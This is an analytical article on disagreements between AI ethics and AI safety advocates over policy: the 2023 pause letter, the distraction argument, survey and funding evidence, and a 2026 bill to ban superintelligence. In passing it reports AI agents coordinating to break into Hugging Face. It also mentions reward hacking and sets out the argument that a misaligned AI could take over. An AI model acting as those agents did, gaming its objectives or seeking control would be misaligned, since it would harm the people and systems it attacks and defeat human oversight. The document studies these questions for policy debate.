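# AI policy proposals judged harmful by AI ethics advocates or by AI safety advocates

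## The two groups, and what it means to call a proposal harmful

Two loose groups of researchers and campaigners want governments to regulate artificial intelligence, but for different reasons. AI ethics advocates prioritize the harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. AI safety advocates prioritize the catastrophes that more advanced AI might cause, including human extinction. The two groups often back the same bills, but people in one sometimes conclude that a policy popular in the other would do harm. The dispute drew wide attention in March 2023, when researchers who study AI's harms to society attacked an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts the episode.

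### Origins and concerns

AI ethics grew out of the study of systems already in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces it to older research on the social effects of algorithms, which gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harms. Its researchers meet mainly at the conferences on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists biased facial recognition and job-application software among the group's typical concerns, along with mass surveillance, exploited workers, autonomous weapons and the environmental impact of data centres. Its best-known figure is probably Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models.

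Worry about machines escaping human control is older than either field. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a 1960 essay, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recalls. The present safety community took shape from the early 2000s. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how it formed around the study of extinction risks and around effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible with limited resources. Web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions connected its members, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into it, until his exchange went bankrupt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied many of the founding ideas. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned some of them into an engineering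 agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns its score in a way its designers did not intend.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers tend to blame failures on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame them on a social and technical system that reproduces old inequities at scale. Someone who holds the ethics view will ask whose objective it was.

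Safety advocates use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bristow and colleagues note that ethics advocates sometimes use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who says his sympathies lie mostly with the safety side, sets out that side's basic argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). The argument has three premises. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world. People could do this in the not-too-distant future. Unless its makers manage to align its goals with human values, the machine may develop quite different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. Anyone who accepts all three premises has to conclude that building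 ever more capable systems before solving the problem of aligning their goals risks the end of humanity.

Much of the disagreement over policy comes from different views of how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. Bristow and colleagues write that safety advocates generally expect continued progress to eventually produce systems nobody can control, while ethics advocates think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values, so they could want different laws even if they agreed on the probabilities. The safety agenda mostly gives weight to the number of people affected, including future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

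Catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk because it includes mass casualties or very large damage short of extinction. Each law sets its own threshold, and one bill in the US House of Representatives counts the death of more than 50 people, according to Mint's *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. Safety proposals often apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so GPT-4 qualified in March 2023 but would fall far short now. Ethics advocates have less reason to care how capable a model is, because a simple program for scoring job applicants can discriminate as much as a sophisticated one.

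### People who fit both groups, or neither

Much of the work called "AI safety" has nothing to do with extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that perform badly when their data contain errors or unusual cases. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider an even broader account, on which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI systems is safety research, including a bias audit. They point out that this account doesn't match the way many safety researchers and organisations talk.

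Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and asked about their disciplines instead of using the two labels, to avoid excluding people who belonged to neither field. The sample had 32 technical researchers, 26 who study social and technical questions together, 25 in governance and 10 in normative work such as philosophy.

Politics has mixed the groups further. In March 2026 a coalition that included the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups issued 34 principles for AI. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the headings included keeping humans in charge, a classic safety concern, and avoiding concentrations of power, a classic ethics concern. The essay *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the safety community itself into a camp that tends to accept voluntary commitments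 by companies and a camp that wants binding standards. So "the ethics view" or "the safety view" of a bill is only shorthand for what particular people have said. The labels show which harms a person puts first, so they aren't needed for someone who doesn't rank those harms.

### Two attempts to measure the divide

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how often AI ethics and AI safety papers deal with the other field. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, going back to 2018, when both conferences were founded. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's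 positions, and again on how far it joined the concerns of both fields in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high, so papers could be sorted into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each measure.

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it or barely mentions it ("disengagement") | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
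| Joins its concerns to its own without engaging its positions ("compartmentalized coexistence") | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Engages its positions and joins the concerns of both ("critical bridging") | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Engages its positions mainly to reject them ("radical confrontation") | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Papers from either group usually don't mention the other, and open attacks are rare. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to contain one. This fits the impression of Häggström, who expected the two sides to accuse each other equally but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from ethicists.

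Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but the scores behind their 95.4% figure cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on the inner circuits of a language model may leave out racial discrimination simply because it is about circuits. The scores were also only partly checked. The two researchers scored by hand all 172 papers that the scoring model had first placed in a rarer category, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 others. If the model had overlooked engagement in 2% of those others, the total of 163 engaged papers would grow by about 40%. Agreement between the researchers and the model was modest at first and became substantial after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the later figure is not a fully independent check.

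Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labeled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched only that field's keywords, and mixed otherwise, then labeled authors based on their papers. In the resulting network of co-authors, 83.1% of links joined people with the same label.

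Roytburg and Miller read this as more than four in five collaborations taking place between authors who work exclusively in one field. That is hard to reconcile with their own count, in which 51% of the 4,564 people in the network, all with at least two papers in the collection, were mixed. They don't explain how they counted links between mixed authors. Some of their other evidence for a split is weaker than it appears. The best-connected 5% of authors are on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. A few prolific people connect the network whatever they work on. The evidence about distance is better. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Oddly, the figure for pairs of ethics authors is even lower, at 15.0%.

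So the fields are separate, though probably less so than either headline number suggests. Neither study recorded what anyone thinks of a bill. The closest evidence is a further analysis by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who used a second language model to record the stance of the 163 engaged papers towards particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 stances recorded, about 17 (1.36%) "contest" the risk or the remedy. That label covers claims that a risk is overstated, that a remedy is inadequate and that a remedy is harmful, so claims of harm are rare in these journals and proceedings. Open letters, testimony and essays are better places to look for them, though there too it is easy to mistake "inadequate" for "harmful".

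### The parts of a harm judgement

Calling a proposal harmful means claiming that adopting it would leave people worse off than a stated alternative would. The claim has five parts: the proposal, the alternative, the people harmed, how the proposal would harm them, and the evidence.

A judgment that a proposal is harmful has to refer to a specific version, such as a particular draft of a bill or a particular demand in a letter. Legislators rewrite bills, and a sound objection to one draft may not apply to the next. The judgment also depends on the alternative, which might be no law at all, the law as it stands, or a rival bill. People often don't say which alternative they mean, even though that can settle the argument. A weak law may be better than no law but worse than the strong law it displaced, so two people can agree about everything a law does and still disagree about whether it is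 harmful.

The causal route is the chain of events that leads from adoption to injury. The speaker must say who is hurt at the end of it, and must hold that the loss outweighs any gain to other people. Without that second condition, nearly every law would count as harmful, because nearly every law leaves somebody worse off. A harm judgement can be complete and still be badly supported, because people can observe the effects of a law in force but can only predict those of a proposal that nobody has adopted, perhaps with some support from a similar law elsewhere.

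Three common objections to a proposal do not amount to calling it harmful. Critics may say it is unnecessary, because the danger is not real or existing rules already deal with it; insufficient, because it helps but leaves too much undone; or a low priority, because something else should come first. None of these implies that the proposal would leave anyone worse off, but each can become a harm judgement with one more premise. For example, an insufficient law does harm if it lulls the public into thinking the problem is solved, and a low-priority law does harm if it uses up the only legislative time available. People often disagree mainly about this added premise, and it often has the least evidence behind it.

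Suppose a critic says, "Testing chatbots for knowledge of nerve agents does nothing for a woman whose benefits a computer cut off." The complaint may be fair, but it is not a harm judgement, because the woman is no worse off with the tests than without them.

Now suppose the critic says, "If parliament spends this session on nerve-agent tests, the benefits bill will fail, and thousands of claimants will go on losing payments to a faulty program." This claim includes a proposal, an alternative (a session spent on the benefits bill), a route to harm and identifiable victims, but no evidence. The critic would have to show that parliament has time for only one of the bills and that the benefits bill would otherwise have passed.

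A third critic says, "Making every developer audit its models for bias will hand the future to whoever cares least about safety." This sounds like the most serious of the three charges, but it is the least complete. The critic doesn't say what the alternative to the audits is, or why they would slow careful developers more than careless ones. A charitable listener could fill these gaps, but only by adding arguments the critic didn't make.

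Most of the harm judgements that ethics and safety advocates made between 2023 and 2026 follow one of six routes:

- Lost attention: warnings of extinction draw attention, money and law-making away from present harms.
- Concentrated power: licences for AI developers, or agreements among them to slow down, entrench the largest companies.
- Uncontrolled spread or lost scrutiny: publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone misuse it, while withholding them stops outsiders from examining it.
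- Misdirected burdens: a law against present harms puts its costs or duties in the wrong place.
- Traded-away protections: federal safety rules arrive together with preemption, the displacement of state laws on the same matter.
- Narrowed official remits: a government body or code takes up one group's concerns and drops the other's.

### Why companies and investors count separately

Companies and investors also say that AI rules would do harm, and some of their arguments closely match those of ethics advocates. The most common shared argument concerns regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes as turning regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of particular groups, in this case the regulated companies. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that an industry has more money than the scattered public and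 more reason to care about the details of a rule. The danger is greater where technology changes fast and companies know much more than their regulators, as with AI. Access to lawmakers also helps companies shape the rules, and Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that participants in a US Senate subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

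*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but maintains that one form of capture, in which technology companies lobby for rules to keep competitors out, has been rare. According to the paper, companies have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

Ethics advocates apply the idea to existential risk. Bristow and colleagues include the criticism that talk of extinction encourages burdensome rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Investors who want AI to advance faster similarly accuse those who warn of catastrophe of being a front for companies that hope to crush their rivals through regulation, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development and independent audits, other technology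 leaders asked whether he was exaggerating the danger to hold back competitors, Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*.

Ethics advocates and the investors The Standard describes share this premise, but they judge the harm differently because they want different alternatives. An ethics advocate who objects to a licensing law on these grounds typically wants other rules, such as ones aimed at discrimination or at the power of the same large companies. The investors oppose regulation in general, so they would like the ethics advocate's preferred bill no better and might fight it harder.

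Investors and companies also have money at stake. That does not make their arguments wrong, and evidence about the cost of a rule counts the same whoever supplies it. But an investor's objection does not show what ethics advocates think, and counting it as theirs makes the two groups look more divided than they are. Some people may benefit from that impression. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* suggests that stirring up conflict among supporters of regulation is a good way to prevent any regulation from passing.

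The same caution applies to companies that emphasize safety. Anthropic's position on a bill is a company's position, even though its chief executive warns of catastrophe and many of its staff share that worry. An employee who speaks personally, or who resigns in order to speak, is a different case. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic for that reason in September 2026.

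## Warnings of extinction and attention to present harms

Researchers who criticized the March 2023 pause letter argued that warnings of catastrophe are themselves dangerous because they draw attention away from people AI already hurts. Ethics advocates have made the same argument against later warnings, most recently in autumn 2026. This claim is hard to test because there are few records of what people focus on.

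### The pause letter and the reply from DAIR

In its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols should ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue during the pause.

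The institute also wanted lasting changes: dedicated regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Elon Musk. Musk's foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

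The first work cited in the letter's footnotes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), the paper over which Timnit Gebru had left Google. Gebru had written it with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, and all four objected to the letter citing it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, published their reply on 31 March (DAIR 2023).

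They accused the letter's writers of hype, arguing that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and so trust it uncritically. Bender added on Twitter that nobody had built a digital mind or was building one, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The Future of Life Institute's staff replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that existing systems could already compete with people at a very wide range of tasks, and said they knew of no natural barrier to further progress. They acknowledged that they might be wrong, but thought the consequences would be profound if they were right.

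This objection mixes a claim about minds with a claim about abilities, and the claim about abilities has become less plausible. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the episode as a glimpse of what safety advocates fear. Such a system can be dangerous without having a mind, and people can trust it too much whether or not it has one.

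The four researchers next criticized longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms, and they linked the institute to a vision of enhanced posthumans, colonies in space and trillions of digital people. They also pointed out that a footnote in the letter lists eugenics as an example of a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects, when eugenics has already done great harm. The point about the footnote is fair, but the rest is an objection to the institute's motives. A reader who rejects longtermism entirely still has reason enough to want a pause if they think AI might kill people now alive.

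The four researchers' third complaint was that talking as though the machine acts obscures the responsibility of the company that built it. They insisted that the builders be held accountable, and wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when media are synthetic, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' outputs.

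Much of this is compatible with the letter, which also asked for liability. The four researchers said they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarking and provenance systems, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money shouldn't either. They overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because one of the harms they listed was the spread of synthetic media, which watermarking is meant to address. Their criticism was stronger on labour and data, since the letter doesn't mention exploited workers or the taking of other people's work.

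In their reply, the four judged the letter's language and priorities harmful, but did not claim that six months without a larger model would leave anyone worse off. They criticised the race to build ever larger systems as a choice driven by profit. They wanted a public debate about exploitation and corporate power, leading to rules on transparency. Mitchell did raise a practical problem with the pause, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training.

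The Future of Life Institute answered that present harms and extinction risks were "not mutually exclusive". It said it had supported the European Union's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. It also gave examples of attention spreading from one set of problems to the other, such as UNESCO's use of the letter to press governments to move faster on its global principles of AI ethics. The institute had an interest in making this case, but such examples are relevant evidence on whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms.

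### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counts more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

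Critics gained a new argument when chief executives signed the statement. The pause letter had included a demand that companies stop doing something, but the statement contained no specific demand, so a company could sign it without committing to anything. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from the concrete harms of AI. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* quotes Baker and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought the executives were bluffing, like someone in a bar shouting to be held back. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

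In a June editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". By then the subject had reached senior levels of government. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly response to the editorial, mentions the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. The charge of distraction is serious because a subject that occupies heads of government might crowd other issues out of a legislature.

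### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected the charge from editorials, blog posts and interviews and rebuilt it as a formal argument:

1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
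   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their bills at AI that might exist later.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So the discussion distracts from dealing with those harms.

The paper rejects most of it. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the verdict is not from a neutral party, but readers can check the reasoning.

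Requiring all four effects makes the argument too easy to refute, because the effect on legislation would be enough by itself. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, relied only on the effects on legislation and funding when she argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention.

**Investment.** Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise, and they suggest that ChatGPT caused both the spending and the worry. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Big Technology replies that warnings which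 lead politicians to propose hearings and pauses would be terrible marketing for companies that need to grow fast. Both arguments are guesses about investors' behavior, and neither includes data on it. Swoboda and colleagues add that if the warnings did bring in money, some of it could go to work on present harms. That seems unlikely for money raised to build larger models.

Technology executives are prominent in the debate, and several signed the statement of May 2023. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed it too. They attribute the executives' prominence to the power and resources they already had, and observe that the tobacco and energy industries dominated their own debates by playing risks down. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender argues that reporters are credulous towards insiders, whether they promise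 wonders or predict doom, and treat outside critics as professional sceptics. That could be true even if executives would have been prominent without the warnings, because the warnings may affect whom else reporters consult.

Evidence about how companies frame AI risks is thin on both sides. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a scandal, but not what its lobbyists prefer to discuss.

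California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians can attend to present harms while discussing future ones. They are clearly right about that, but a critic could still argue that there would have been more such laws, or stronger ones, without the talk of extinction, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

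The second premise is that attention is zero-sum, so one cause can gain it only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this isn't always so, though they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about losing control of the model may think that effort wasted. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the pause letter cites, answers the premise more directly. It argues that the social and political damage from existing AI may make other existential risks worse. If that is right, safety advocates have a reason to work on some of the same problems as ethics advocates, although parliamentary time would still be limited.

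Even if warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, this does not show that the warnings are harmful unless that attention would otherwise have led to some protection. Critics rarely say what protection that would have been.

### What the surveys show

The best experiment on the subject is in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online surveys between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

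Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The headlines about extinction worked as one would expect, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction hypothesis predicts that they should also have lowered the ratings of present harms:

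| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The figures in brackets are P values, adjusted for the large number of hypotheses; a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Only the increase in the first survey is clearly more than chance. The only result that supports distraction, the drop of 0.42 in May, just misses the usual threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and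 Gilardi's title is slightly stronger than their text, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

A larger sample would not fix one limit of the survey design. Participants who rate each danger separately can give every one a ten, but a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. Two of the surveys did ask for rankings, but the published test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms uses the separate ratings.

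*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay from the safety side, concludes from the experiment that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) better interprets the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, which leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

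A much smaller survey, with 82 respondents, did include questions about policy. The order of its questions about AI safety and AI bias varied, and respondents who began with safety were more favourable to policies against bias than the others (a standardised effect of 0.23). People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other (a correlation of 0.28). With so few respondents, either number could easily be off by a lot. But the result is in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument implies, as is most of what Hoes and Gilardi found.

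Extinction may attract less public attention than other concerns about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation. On this evidence, safety campaigners who want public support should talk more about present harms.

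### What the records of money and lawmaking show

For evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a 2023 review by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side. The review covers policy, internet searches, Twitter followers and grants, and includes a comparison with environmentalism.

The evidence from policy is mixed. Biden's executive order covered a wide range of present harms, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better placed to handle bias and misinformation, which is a reasonable explanation if those processes were addressing these problems.

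The search data cover fourteen topics, including present harms, well-known ethics advocates and their organisations. The review estimates how interest in each topic changed when interest in existential risk rose, controlling for general interest in AI. Ten of the fourteen show no clear effect. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Ethics advocates also gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023.

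Perhaps reporters covering the warnings sought out critics. If so, the critics became better known while the issues they work on did not, which is roughly what they had complained about. But the estimates are too shaky to support much of a theory, because they assume that nothing else, such as a scandal or a product launch, affected searches on both sides at once.

Grants are a better measure, because organisations do compete for money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. DAIR received $1.1 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1 million over three. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide, so some of this money may reflect plans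 made before the warnings, and these figures don't show what has happened since. Still, the organisations that complained of distraction were not running out of money in 2023.

People who compare the AI debate with environmentalism ask whether worry about climate change drew effort away from older problems such as air pollution. Rich countries mostly took up climate change after bringing air pollution under some control, so their experience is little guide to what happens when two problems arise together.

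Like the legislative examples, all this evidence shows that attention to present harms did not collapse, but not how much there would have been without the warnings of extinction. Looking at how a legislature spends its time could get closer to an answer. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the news site Common Dreams collected complaints about the US Congress. One journalist counted almost no hearings on how AI threatens privacy, employment or national security. Paul Williams, who runs a policy organisation, noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was prioritising a bill on college sports. In that committee, at least, attention to extinction was not what prevented work on a law against algorithmic discrimination.

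### From warnings to proposed bans

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of the left and right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. A poll released with the statement found that about two in three American adults did not want superintelligence created, at least until it was proven safe.

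The critics mentioned in the newsletter, such as the policy analyst Dean Ball, complained that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work. They questioned whether it was feasible and did not call it a distraction from present harms. The condition of public consent resembles DAIR's demand in 2023 that affected people should have a say, though the statement does not specify how that consent would be established. Two months later O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticised technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. This criticism overlaps with the 2023 complaints about hype and corporate power, but it works poorly as an argument against a ban, since the people who signed for one evidently think that superintelligence is avoidable.

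Critics renewed their earlier objections in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) is a Turkish translation of an article that Gebru and Bender wrote that month for *MIT Technology Review*. They argue that words like "superintelligence" and "rogue models" advertise AI products as superhuman and help companies avoid accountability by shifting responsibility to the products. Their position is close to that of March 2023. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, added that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in a passage quoted by Prospect that building regulation around a "future fantasy" means losing sight of who holds power and giving up on governing the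 technology that exists. On 1 December Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reported an interview in which Gebru said that hypothetical scenarios about autonomous machines draw attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

Some people in industry also call the extinction warnings a distraction, but for different reasons. Andrew Ng, who helped start Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, is one of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He wanted attention to go to practical engineering and better testing, whereas Gebru wants it to go to discrimination and the power of technology companies.

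The warnings led to a bill on 23 September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

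Sanders and Casar argue for their bill in language ethics advocates often use. In their announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they attack "AI oligarchs" and say a handful of Big Tech chief executives must not write their own rules. But the provisions they list are all about dangerous capabilities and loss of control. None covers discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, and none resembles the duty to disclose training data that DAIR asked for in 2023. Someone who found the pause letter too narrow would have more reason to criticize this bill as too narrow, since the letter at least asked for watermarks and liability.

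Gebru, Bender and Stilgoe criticised the warnings that autumn, and the idea of regulating a fantasy, but that doesn't make them opponents of the bill. Someone who dislikes the word "superintelligence" could still be glad to see the largest AI companies forced to stop, particularly if in 2023 they had described those companies' race as driven by profit.

Others who worry about corporate power have begun to use the extinction warnings instead of resisting them. JB Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, cited the warnings from inside the companies when complaining that the United States had no binding safety standards and no agency able to investigate serious incidents, Common Dreams reports. Branch was calling for regulation in general and did not endorse a ban. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*,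 told readers to be afraid and urged aggressive regulation. Two days later *Jacobin*, further to the left, called the same warnings a sales pitch. So by 2026 suspicion of technology companies did not predict what someone would think of extinction warnings.

The bill also gives the distraction argument a concrete case. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors said it should be a top legislative priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress in November. At the end of that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and said that a pause and a ban must be Congress's top priority, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. People may be able to attend to more than one kind of harm, but a party can give top priority to only a few bills. An ethics advocate who wants a law on automated hiring could reasonably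 ask the sponsors where that law would rank.

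## Licences and slowdown agreements that may strengthen large AI companies

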